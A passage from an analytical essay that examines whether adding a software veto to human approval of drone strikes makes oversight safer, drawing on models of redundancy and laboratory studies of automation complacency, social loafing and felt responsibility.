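Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found the same pattern in a different model, which he tested on professional recruiters. In the model, a recruiter sees a machine's assessment of a job candidate and can spend a fixed amount of effort to learn the truth. Decisions are perfect if the machine is useless, because the recruiter always makes the effort, and also if the machine is perfect, because he doesn't need to. If the machine is somewhere in between, he trusts it whenever it seems sure enough, and is sometimes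 wrong. Improving the machine can therefore make the joint decisions worse. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) shows that an employer who needs people's effort may choose to invest less in an AI's reliability. But moderately worse software for the machine veto in the example would let more wrongful strikes through, so the designers should either improve it or leave it out.

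These results depend on how quickly checking becomes burdensome. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which each further minute finds the same fraction of the remaining errors. A worker who knows the error rate then searches until the chance of a remaining error falls to a fixed level, which depends on how the worker weighs a minute of checking against a missed error. A better machine saves time, but just as many errors get through until the machine is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. In the strike example, the operator's miss rate would rise to the break-even point of 71%, and about 10 wrongful strikes would get through, as they did without the machine. If the machine missed fewer than 20% of wrongful strikes, the operator would stop checking and the total would fall below 10.

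*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) gives a general condition for teams of identical human checkers that also applies to a human paired with a machine. Extra protection makes the system safer only if the marginal cost of care falls by more than 1% when the checker's miss rate rises by 1%. That is, the last bit of care must be so burdensome that giving up a little of it brings most of the relief. With the quadratic cost $ke^2/2$, the condition holds only once the human misses more than half of the errors, which is why the first improvements in the machine make the system less safe. Lijo's search curve lies exactly on the boundary. The dispute therefore depends partly on the empirical question of how tiring it is for a careful officer to become slightly more careful.

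Both models assume that the operator knows how good the machine is. Suppose its makers tested it only on visible errors and announced a miss rate of 10%. In the quadratic model, an operator who believed them would catch 8% and let 12.9 wrongful strikes through. Under Lijo's search curve, the operator would stop checking and let 14 through. Lijo tested something similar with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written financial briefs. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Because the reviewer was software, the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is in people.

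### When the operator knows what the machine cannot see

The harmful results above arise when the operator slackens equally on everything. An operator who knows which errors the machine can't detect has reason to keep checking for those. If the software never checks how old a database entry is, its miss rate for stale entries is 1, and the operator has as much reason to check for them as before.

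Suppose the operator can divide their effort between the two kinds of error and would catch 80% of each without the machine. Under the effort model, they then catch 8% of visible errors and still catch 80% of invisible ones. About 3.7 visible errors and 2 invisible errors pass, for a total of 5.7 instead of 10.9. The operator is as keen to save effort as before and has only learned which errors the machine can't detect.

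The operator could also spend some of the saved time on the invisible errors. If the operator misses 50% of the visible errors but only 10% of the invisible ones, 2 visible errors and 1 invisible error pass. That total of 3 is only slightly more than the 2.8 that would pass if the operator were as careful as before, and the people in misrecorded buildings are safer than they were with one human. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative makes a similar recommendation to companies. Oversight takes less effort when an AI is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people can tell where to look.

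*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food assistance, gives some idea of how much this division of labour helps. It compares reviewing only the cases that software flags with also giving unflagged cases an ordinary review. When the software caught 60% of detectable errors instead of 80%, only 17 jurisdictions reached the target under the first approach and 25 under the second. Even perfect detection could not address the types of error that the software did not recognise. But the simulation kept people's success at correcting flagged errors fixed as the software's detection rate changed, so it left out the human slackening considered here.

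The good case could fail for two reasons. First, operators may not know what the software misses, because a stale entry looks like any other until someone compares it with something newer. Second, the remaining errors are rarer. If the machine blocks 36 of the 50 wrongful strikes and no legitimate ones before the operator looks, the wrongful share of the strikes the operator reviews falls from 5% to about 1.5%. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so an operator who tried just as hard might still have a higher miss rate.

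### Sagan's argument about redundancy

The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known general argument that extra safeguards can backfire. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce.

Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints long passages of Sagan's article, which gives three ways redundancy can fail. A single fault can disable all the safeguards, people can shirk because they expect others to make up for it, and organisations can overcompensate by taking greater risks. He thinks engineers neglect shirking because backup parts in a machine are unaware of each other, while people in an organisation know they have backup. Combining a human veto with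 a machine veto mixes these two cases, since the human knows about the software and may rely on it, but the software works the same way whether or not a human is also checking.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's results depend on the numbers he chose. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards provide no protection. Bunn showed that if each new guard instead multiplied the others' effectiveness by 0.85, total protection would rise much higher and never collapse. No public data existed on how strong the shirking was, so he proposed measuring it in exercises with mock attackers.

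Sagan's numbers are fairly reassuring for a two-key system. If two guards each slacken from 75% to 60% effectiveness and their failures are independent, together they stop 84% of attacks, compared with 75% for one guard alone. Protection collapses only with larger groups. If the officer in the strike example also slackened by 15 points, to a miss rate of 35%, 4.9 wrongful strikes would pass instead of 10.

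Bunn also gave reasons why additional protection might make each person more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and they might stand and fight if there were more of them. A machine key could conceivably have a similar effect if a software warning gave a junior officer the confidence to refuse a strike. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as guards were added, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

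### Taking more risks because a check exists

Overcompensation could cancel the benefit even if the operator stayed fairly careful. Sagan gives the example of child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles, which he says led to more poisonings because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. Downer relates this to risk homeostasis, the theory that people are used to a certain level of risk and respond to greater safety in one area by taking more risks in another.

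Sagan's main example is the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Each critical joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals, the second a backup for the first. Engineers warned that the cold might impair the seals. Four senior managers at the manufacturer first supported a delay, then changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold made both seals less resilient, and the shuttle exploded. Unlike Sagan, the official inquiry emphasised pressure to launch on time, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed rules and habits that had gradually made known problems seem acceptable.

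Downer mentions a case closer to a machine veto, the 1988 crash of an Airbus A320 into trees at an air show in Habsheim, France. Some people blamed the pilot, saying he flew too slowly because he trusted the flight computer to keep the aircraft safe, but the pilot blamed a faulty altimeter.

With a machine veto, the extra risk might come from a commander who holds neither key. A headquarters that trusts the software could propose more strikes, or approve targets on weaker evidence because the software will examine them later. *Flow-by-Flow* gives an example from another field. If AI helps developers send a review agency three times as many applications, and the agency becomes half as likely to make a mistake on each one, it would still approve 50% more harmful applications than before.

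In the invented example, suppose the officer misses 50% of wrongful strikes with the machine in place, and headquarters doubles the number of proposed strikes to 2,000. If the proportion of wrongful strikes stays the same, 14 go ahead, compared with 10 when one careful officer reviewed 1,000. A 43% increase in proposed strikes would cancel the benefit. The result would be worse if the additional targets were more doubtful than the original ones, though it could be better if the extra strikes replaced attacks that nobody would have checked. A unit that tracked only miss rates would record an improvement, from 20% to 14%, even though more wrongful strikes went ahead.

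## Laboratory studies of attention when a machine also checks

We can calculate how much human vigilance would have to fall to cancel the benefit of a machine key, but we need experiments to measure how much it actually falls. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1990s, mostly with students in simulated cockpits and control rooms, where a missed fault hurts nobody. We can therefore learn more from their results about attention than about how officers behave when lives depend on the check.

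### Steady automation and missed faults

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of automation complacency. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems. The software missed some malfunctions, so the participants had to watch the systems too. Its detection rate stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

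After about 20 minutes, people whose software had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose software varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected malfunctions very well regardless of the software's reliability.

This experiment mainly compared software that performed steadily with software whose performance kept changing, and some of the steady software was poor. It therefore does not prove that people watch better machines less carefully, though later writers often cite it as proof. Participants whose software kept changing had a reason to keep looking at it. Participants also did well when monitoring was their only task, which suggests that they were able to monitor the software but were spending their attention on other things. That is mildly reassuring for an officer whose only task is to review one strike at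 a time, but less so for one who is also flying the drone and answering the radio.

### The engine-fire experiment

In a NASA experiment that is probably the most quoted in the field, an automatic checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, also compared crews who worked from memory with crews who worked from a checklist. They concluded that both memorised procedures and automatic checklists discourage crews from gathering information. A crew using an automatic checklist may rely on it for the state of the aircraft instead of reading the instruments.

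The reported error rates, 75% with the automatic checklist and 25% with the paper one, may rest on very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes what was probably the same simulation, in which twelve airline crews flew a routine trip of four flights. Some crews had a paper checklist, some had an electronic one that required them to confirm each item, and some had an electronic one that marked completed items automatically. If four crews used each version, then three crews made the error with the automatic checklist and one with the paper checklist, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The experiment is therefore a poor measure of how common errors of commission are, though it illustrates one well.

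### What people miss when an aid raises no alert

The psychologist Linda Skitka describes a larger experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong, but that the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction for another 6.

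| Type of event | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid announced correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events that the aid failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. (The report's discussion gives a detection rate of 65% with the aid, but its averages imply 59%, and only 59% fits the overall total.) In the third row, the students without the aid seem to have received full marks by default because they had no wrong instruction to follow.

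Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the finding as a cause for alarm about modern cockpits, but the students with the aid did better overall. A machine veto can't recommend a strike, so the first two rows are the most relevant to it. On the 94 events in those rows, students with the aid were right 92% of the time, compared with 83% for students without it. The aid made the whole system more accurate but made people much worse at catching the aid's own failures, as in the invented example of the misrecorded school.

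The students made these errors even though, on average, they underestimated the aid, thinking it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.44 for errors of omission. This gives Cummings some support, although Skitka asked the question after the flights, and students who had done badly may have used the aid as an explanation. Responsibility for watching gauges and a map is also very different from responsibility for a death.

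Skitka then tested whether a second person would help by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 two-person crews. The second crew member shared the monitoring but also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the 6 unannounced events, or 31%, and having a second person made no significant difference. Two independent checkers who each missed 31% would together miss only about 10%. Multiplying miss rates this way, which makes two-key systems look so safe, badly overestimated the benefit of a second person here, even though both crew members had been asked to watch the same screen.

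### Why attention moves away from a reliable machine

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people direct their attention. An operator with several tasks can't watch everything at once. When checks keep finding the machine correct, the operator gradually spends less time on them and more on tasks where that time seems more useful. Psychologists call this learned carelessness. It can reinforce itself, because an operator who checks less often finds fewer of the machine's errors and so overestimates its reliability.

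A better machine speeds up this learning. Suppose 5% of proposed strikes are wrongful. If the software misses one wrongful strike in 10, an officer who reviews everything it passes will encounter an error about once in every 200 proposals. If it misses one in 100, the officer will encounter one about once in every 2,000. The officer could work for months without a case where careful checking made a difference, and would be out of the habit of looking for errors when one did get past the software.

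According to the review, complacency affects experts as well as beginners, simple practice doesn't cure it, and training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. Skitka's experiment with crews suggests a partial exception. When the experimenters explained both kinds of error beforehand, participants followed an average of 2.59 of 6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But the explanation made no difference to errors of omission, which are the main danger with a machine veto. It may be easier to remember to question an instruction that has just appeared on the screen than to notice a missing one.

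Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, point out that researchers traditionally explained automation bias by divided attention, but that a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera also found it when people had only one task, such as looking for cancer in scans or interpreting heart traces. This seems to conflict with the 1993 finding that people performed well when monitoring was their only task. The results probably differ because a fault on a simple display is easy to see once someone looks, while a scan takes effort to interpret even when nothing else needs attention. Reviewing a strike is more like reading a scan, so giving an officer fewer other duties might not be enough to prevent automation bias.

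Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, which they compare to negligence, people follow a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, without consulting easily available contrary evidence. For example, an officer might approve a strike on a building without opening the recent photographs of it. In the strong form, which they compare to deferring to an authority, people know about the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. This would be the case if the officer opened the photographs, saw a playground, and still approved the strike because the software gave no alert.

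Whether people err through deference to a computer or through inattention may depend on how hard the evidence is to find. In early research by Skitka and her colleagues, people's belief in the authority of computers strongly predicted whether they obeyed a computer that contradicted information in front of them. When people had to look for the information, attention and effort mattered more than belief. Cummings's concern that software becomes a legitimate authority better fits cases where the contradictory information is already in view. An officer who has to search through several maps and databases might miss an error without deferring to the software.

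These differences affect what a commander should do about a missed error. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" hides several mechanisms and can lead organisations to choose the wrong remedy. More training is a common response, but it doesn't address every cause.

### Sharing the monitoring with another person

In the experiments so far, the machine both checked and told people what it had found. Research on social loafing is more relevant to independent checks and backstops, where people know only that another check exists. Karau and Williams reviewed this research in 1993 and found that people loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual work, when the task seems unimportant, when they expect their partner to do well, and when their work duplicates the partner's. An officer whose decisions a machine can veto duplicates the work of a partner with a good reputation,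 and may never receive an individual score, but the importance of the task should reduce loafing.

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports a test of loafing among people who monitored the same software. The 36 participants, all but one of them students, worked in a simulated chemical plant control room. They ordered chemicals, replaced coolant, and watched software that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, a participant had to click on two readings. The experimenters told a randomly chosen half of the participants that the person at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

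Participants working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while those with a partner checked 85. Over the 48 minutes, the number of checks rose slightly among those working alone and fell slightly among those with a partner, so loafing grew with experience, at least over this short period.

Two partners together covered 125 diagnoses. If they had each checked as often as the people working alone, and chosen independently which diagnoses to check, they would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore removed about half of the expected gain. Cymek and colleagues went further and concluded that loafing can cancel the entire gain from a second person, because the difference between 125 and the 112 covered by one person working alone was not statistically significant. But with so few participants, the result is also compatible with a real improvement. The experiment can't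 provide a miss rate, because the software never made a mistake.

The participants with a partner checked about a quarter less than those who worked alone. They understood that they were not solely responsible for the monitoring, but they reported feeling just as liable and as motivated as the people working alone.

Cymek ran two more experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), this time with software that sometimes failed. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team score found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than one person. Others who shared the monitoring but expected individual feedback checked and detected failures about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

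The lack of any benefit without individual feedback is surprising, because a 25% loss shouldn't normally be enough to cancel the value of a second person. Let $d$ be the share of failures that one person finds alone. Two partners who each find $0.75d$, independently of each other, together find

$$1-(1-0.75d)^2 = 1.5d - 0.5625d^2.$$

This is greater than $d$ whenever $d$ is below about 0.89. So if the team truly gained nothing, either people working alone already found about nine failures in ten, or partners tended to miss the same ones. The second possibility would be more worrying for a two-key system, because each checker could seem competent alone and both could still miss the same failure.

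The effect of feedback suggests that a second checker need not make people careless if they expect someone to review their individual results. This is consistent with Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's finding that people who expected to justify their performance made fewer errors. Individual feedback should also be easier to arrange with a machine partner than a human one, because a computer can record its own verdict and the officer's separately. The record is useful only if someone later finds out which strikes were wrongful.

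### A robot that inspects first

These loafing experiments used human partners, and people might not loaf with a machine. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people filled gift bags with coloured cotton balls, either alone or with a human or robot partner. Those with a partner filled as many bags as those working alone and made no more mistakes, though those with the robot tended to report making the least effort. Another research group found that a robot's presence could change people's performance in the same way as a human's, including by improving it on simple tasks.

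In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) report the closest test of the second-key question. They asked 42 students to find defects in pictures of circuit boards. One group worked alone. The other received boards that a robot arm called Panda had supposedly already inspected, with red marks around the defects it had found. The robot's inspection was staged, but everyone watched it move a camera over a tray of boards beforehand, and participants could hear it working behind a partition.

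Each participant examined the same 320 pictures, which contained 96 defects, over about 90 minutes. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each picture people uncovered and how long they took. The robot marked every defect correctly in the first three-quarters of the session but missed 5 of 24 in the last quarter.

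People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, and people working after the robot found 3.30. The miss rates were therefore about 15% and 34%, so people who knew the robot had already checked missed more than twice as many of the defects it had overlooked.

A human and robot together still did far better than a human alone. People without the robot missed about 19 of the 96 defects. The robot left only five unmarked, and people working with it missed an average of 1.7 of those, so fewer than 2 of 96 would have got through as long as people left the correct marks in place. If human miss rates rose from 15% to 34% whatever the robot's quality, the robot would have to miss more than about 45% of defects before the pair did worse than one person. People probably wouldn't trust such a poor robot enough to become that much less careful.

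The evidence for the rise itself is weaker than these figures suggest. The difference rests on only five defects. The reported probability of getting such a result by chance is 2.9%, but it appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test gives about 7%, which psychologists don't usually treat as significant. The groups may also have differed from the start, because participants signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, a "human–robot-collaboration study" or a "visual-inspection study". People who chose to work with a robot may have been more inclined to trust one.

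### Looking but not seeing

Both groups uncovered about 90% of each picture, and both became faster at about the same rate, from 19 seconds per picture at the start to 11 at the end. The researchers had expected people with the robot to uncover less of each picture or spend less time on it. The two groups also gave similar ratings of their own effort and performance.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch suggest that people with the robot kept up the routine of moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed. They call this "looking but not seeing". In an earlier study by Manzey and colleagues, some people who worked with an automated assistant opened all the information they needed to detect an error but missed the error, and afterwards had no idea what the information had been. Similarly, in research on airline pilots, most looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but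 didn't notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

Looking without seeing doesn't fit neatly into either weak or strong automation bias. The person has consulted the evidence, so they haven't simply failed to check, but they never notice any conflict with the machine, so they can't be deferring to it either. An officer could open every photograph of a target, leave each one on the screen for the usual time, and still not see the playground. The military would need a test with a known right answer to detect this decline, because the officer's clicks and viewing times would look normal.

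The students also said they felt responsible for the task, whether or not they worked with the robot. This is the clearest evidence so far that vigilance can fall without any moral buffer. But it comes from a single statement that participants rated on a seven-point scale at the end of the session, and the study was too small to detect any but large differences between the groups. Someone can also feel fully responsible for inspecting a circuit board because so little depends on it. Still, the result shows that a commander can't assume officers are checking carefully just because they sincerely report feeling responsible.

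Lack of practice, rather than lack of effort, may explain the missed defects. By the time the robot made its first mistake, people working alone had found nearly 60 defects. Those working with the robot had seen 72 defects with red marks already around them and had never needed to find one unaided. This would still be a drawback of using the robot, but telling people to concentrate wouldn't fix it. They might get the practice they need if they searched some boards before seeing the robot's marks.

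### From circuit boards to strikes

Training may not protect officers who approve strikes, even though they have far more of it than the students in these experiments. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots in simulated flights that gave them chances to make errors of omission and commission. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the more experienced pilots in that research were more prone to errors of omission than less experienced ones. The attention account would predict this, because experienced pilots have usually seen the automation work correctly many more times.

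The low stakes are harder to allow for. People loaf less on tasks they consider important, so an officer might stay alert where a student would not. But laboratory participants know they are being studied, and Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch think loafing could therefore be stronger in ordinary work. Their participants also worked for 90 minutes, and about a quarter of the pictures showed a defect. An officer might review strikes for months and see very few wrongful ones, and rare targets are easier to overlook.

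The order of the checks also limits what the circuit-board study can show about weapons. The robot went first and its partners saw its marks. This arrangement resembles software that screens strikes before an officer sees them. Cymek's three experiments with human partners are closer to independent checks. None of these experiments tested a machine safeguard that acts only after the human has decided.

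A backstop might reduce attention less than the robot did, since the officer would have no marks to follow. Each blocked strike would also show that the officer had approved something doubtful, which is a form of the individual feedback that kept people careful in Cymek's experiments. The opposite is also possible, because people who shared the monitoring with a human partner checked less even though they never saw the partner's answers. The effect may depend largely on whether anyone reads the record of blocked strikes. Officers who have to explain each one have a reason to find the error first, but if they never hear about them, they may learn only that mistakes have no consequences.

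## Experiments on how responsible people feel when a machine limits their choices

In the inspection experiments, people knew that a robot had gone first but could still choose any action, whereas a machine veto removes an option. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility by having software block some of the actions available to a person overseeing a drone.

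### When only one option is left

The 274 participants, recruited online, each watched ten 40-second videos of a parcel-delivery drone flying by itself. After 30 seconds a sound signalled a critical situation, such as a low battery or an obstacle ahead, and the display highlighted the relevant readings. Ten seconds later the video disappeared and six actions came up, including flying higher, turning left and landing immediately. A simulated AI greyed out any actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one, depending on the participant's group. Participants had seven seconds to choose.

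In each of the first nine situations, exactly one action would save the drone, and the software always left that action available. The researchers therefore call the software perfectly accurate, although whenever it left more than one option, at least one was wrong. In the tenth situation, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would have a crash to judge. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" and with similar statements about the system and its developer.

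People with one option felt much less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from each other. Felt responsibility therefore dropped when the last real choice disappeared, rather than declining steadily as the software took options away. The number of options accounts for about 36% of the variation in people's ranked answers (the test statistic, 98.87, divided by one less than the number of participants), which is a very large effect for a psychology experiment.

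The moral buffer that Cummings described distances people from harm they do cause, so this result is not quite an example of it. People with a single option could only take it or do nothing, and doing nothing also crashed the drone, so it was reasonable for them to feel less responsible. They also saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash. The people with several options took responsibility for the crash even though the experimenters had made it unavoidable for every group.

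Responsibility also did not clearly pass to the machine. If people had offloaded it, those with one option should have blamed the software much more than those with more options, but the number of options accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how responsible people held the software. Faas and colleagues describe these judgments as unchanged in their abstract, but their results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six options. Judgments of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

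People with one option also decided faster and saved more drones, which was almost inevitable because the only action they could select was the right one. More surprisingly, cutting six options to two brought no significant improvement. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, explains that the wrong actions left open were the ones people had chosen most often in a previous study. The software was therefore mostly removing actions that few people would have taken. A machine veto would be just as useless if it blocked only strikes that no officer would approve.

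Participants could also refuse every action, but they rarely did. Faas and colleagues give a total of 44 refusals in their discussion, but the counts for the four groups add up to 50. Their total of 2,800 decisions also fits the 280 people they recruited rather than the 274 they analysed. On any of these figures, refusals made up less than 2% of decisions. The low rate is weak evidence of whether officers would hold fire, because refusing could never save the drone, whereas holding fire does prevent a wrongful strike.

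The earlier paper also found that people with one option felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than people with two or six. Both gaps widened over the ten rounds. Among people who had a choice, each extra point of felt autonomy on the seven-point scale was associated with about 5 percentage points more accuracy, though saving drones may have made people feel autonomous rather than the reverse. Motivation did not differ between the groups, but participants used the software for only about ten minutes, while an officer might work with a veto for years.

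### Measuring the sense of agency

People's ratings of their own responsibility may reflect what they think they ought to feel. Psychologists have therefore looked for less direct measures of a related experience, the sense of agency. This is the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* illustrates it with a firing squad in which one rifle holds a blank. A soldier who fires may doubt that his bullet killed the prisoner, but he knows he pulled the trigger, so he still has a sense of agency over the shot.

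The usual indirect measure of the sense of agency is intentional binding. When people press a key and hear a tone a moment later, they tend to judge the delay as shorter than the same delay between two events they had no part in. Researchers have taken a greater shortening as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used this measure with 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, who supervised a simulated aircraft and had to change its course when another aircraft appeared on the flight path. At the lowest level of automation, participants chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At each higher level the software took over one more of these steps, until participants only watched. With each increase in automation, participants judged the delay between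 engaging the command and seeing its result as longer, and gave lower ratings of how far they had caused the manoeuvre.

People finished with the same button press at three of the four levels, but the press felt less like their own act when the software had chosen the heading. That fits the worry about programs that propose targets for a human who mostly confirms them. A machine veto adds a step but still leaves the officer to study the target and decide, so this experiment gives little reason to expect the officer's sense of agency to fall.

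Two experiments varied the number of choices directly. Barlas and Obhi (2013), in *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, gave students one, three or seven buttons to choose from, all of which produced the same tone. Overall binding was strongest with seven buttons and weakest with one, and only the difference between those two conditions was significant. Barlas and Kopp (2018), in *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding*, offered between one and four keys. As the number of keys increased, the average estimated delay fell gradually, from 432 milliseconds with one key to 407 with four, and people's ratings of control rose.

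Differences in method may explain why Barlas and Kopp found a gradual rise while the drone experiment found a single drop. Barlas and Kopp's participants experienced and rated every number of choices one after another, so they could notice small differences, while each person in the drone experiment saw only one version and judged one crash. The questions also differed, and someone can feel slightly less in control without feeling less responsible for the result.

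There is serious doubt about binding as a measure of the sense of agency. *The sense of agency in near and far space* (Kong, Vernet and Farnè, 2026) compared people in virtual reality who pressed a button to switch on a light with people whose finger the experimenter pushed down. The delay before the light seemed equally short in both cases, and shorter than when the light came on without any press. Kong and colleagues also cite evidence that binding can arise because people see one event as causing another, or can predict it, even without any intention.

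Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, found clear binding among 78 people, but those with the strongest binding were not the ones who felt most sure that they had caused the tones. Berberian's result can still hold, because it compared levels of automation within each person, whereas Dewey and Knoblich compared one person with another. But their finding means an air force couldn't use binding to find out which of its officers felt responsible. The measure also works over short delays, at most 2.25 seconds in Berberian's experiment, and a missile fired from a drone usually takes longer to land.

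### Cadets who decide on drone strikes

Adriana Salatino, a psychologist at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, and her colleagues have studied feelings of responsibility in people training to make lethal decisions. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), 31 cadets played the role of drone operators. A grid showed the positions of friendly troops and, on most trials, one enemy. If the cadets held fire when an enemy was present, five friendly soldiers would die. If they attacked, they would kill the enemy but might also kill friendly troops nearby. For example, if ten soldiers were close enough to face a 40% risk of death, an attack would kill four of them on average, one fewer than holding fire.

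The cadets worked with three levels of help. The most basic outlined the danger area around the enemy, the next added a gauge of the risk to friendly troops, and the third replaced the gauge with a recommendation on whether to attack. After each block of trials, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Help from the software | Average felt responsibility | Choices with the lowest expected losses |
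|---|---|---|
| Danger area only | 84 | 94.1% |
| Danger area and risk gauge | 72 | 92.6% |
| Danger area and recommendation | 59 | 95.8% |

The cadets' ratings of their own responsibility fell by 25 points between the first level and the third, while their decisions were at least as good. Decision quality differed significantly only between the gauge and the recommendation. The share of attacks did not change significantly, and neither did the cadets' estimates of the delay between their decision and a tone. Salatino and colleagues treated these estimates as a measure of binding, but they ran no comparison trials in which cadets were passive. Kong and colleagues argue that without such a baseline, researchers measure only errors in judging time.

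In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 cadets and officers a larger set of dilemmas, with scenarios that also included civilians and infrastructure. In some blocks, an AI made a recommendation after participants had studied the scenario but before they decided. This time, participants rated how responsible they felt after seeing the outcome of each decision. The average rating was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. Having 4 seconds to decide instead of 15 lowered the average by another 2.4 points.

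A drop of 6 points on a 200-point scale is small, and people with the AI still felt largely responsible. The much bigger drop in the pilot may have come partly from how the researchers asked. A cadet who rates a block of decisions without a recommendation and then a block with one can easily guess that the difference is supposed to matter. The drone-delivery experiment avoided this problem because each participant saw only one version.

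Advice also resembles an order. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* describes research in which people felt less agency when coerced into an action than when they chose it freely, and those who gave the orders felt less agency than when they acted themselves. A cadet who follows a recommendation to attack can share the decision with whatever recommended it. A veto never recommends an attack, so these results probably overstate how much felt responsibility a veto would remove.

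### Feeling responsible and checking carefully

These experiments show that felt responsibility can fall without making decisions worse. Performance can also suffer without a drop in felt responsibility. In the circuit-board study, people working after a robot missed more of the defects it had overlooked than people working alone did, but both groups reported feeling equally responsible. A questionnaire about responsibility would therefore have given a commander reason to worry about the cadets but not the inspectors, even though it was the inspectors who performed worse.

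Accuracy is no better as a substitute for either measure. In the drone-delivery experiment, people with one option would have earned the same score whether they watched carefully or clicked without looking. They could not save a drone by noticing a mistake in the software's choice, because the action it left open was right in the first nine rounds and nothing could prevent the tenth crash. Their shorter decision times don't show how carefully they watched the video, because timing started only after it ended. They also had to justify every decision in writing, which probably kept them more attentive than in ordinary work. Faas and colleagues measured how well the person and the software did together, which can improve even as the person contributes less.

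Cummings's argument also requires that people check less *because* they feel less responsible. *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint about military cadets and officers in a similar bombing task, comes closer to testing this, since the AI's advice was sometimes obviously wrong. Participants with the AI were more likely to make the wrong and morally questionable choices it recommended, and they felt less responsible overall. But they seemed to readjust their sense of responsibility when the advice was wrong. If feeling less responsible had caused the errors, the drop in responsibility should have been clearest in those cases. Participants may also have rated their responsibility too late to show what they felt while deciding.

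Both effects could still have a common cause. An officer who believes the software is excellent has reason to look less carefully and to feel less answerable, even if neither leads to the other. In that case, making officers feel more responsible might ease a commander's concern about moral buffering without preventing any more wrongful strikes.

### A veto that seldom blocks anything

A good machine veto would rarely leave an officer with only one option. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 proposed strikes, the software recognises and blocks 36 of the 50 wrongful ones. If it screens strikes first, the officer can still fire or hold on the other 964. If it checks strikes after the officer decides, the officer has both options in all 1,000 cases. A careful officer would approve only 8 of the errors the software can recognise, of which the software would block about 7.

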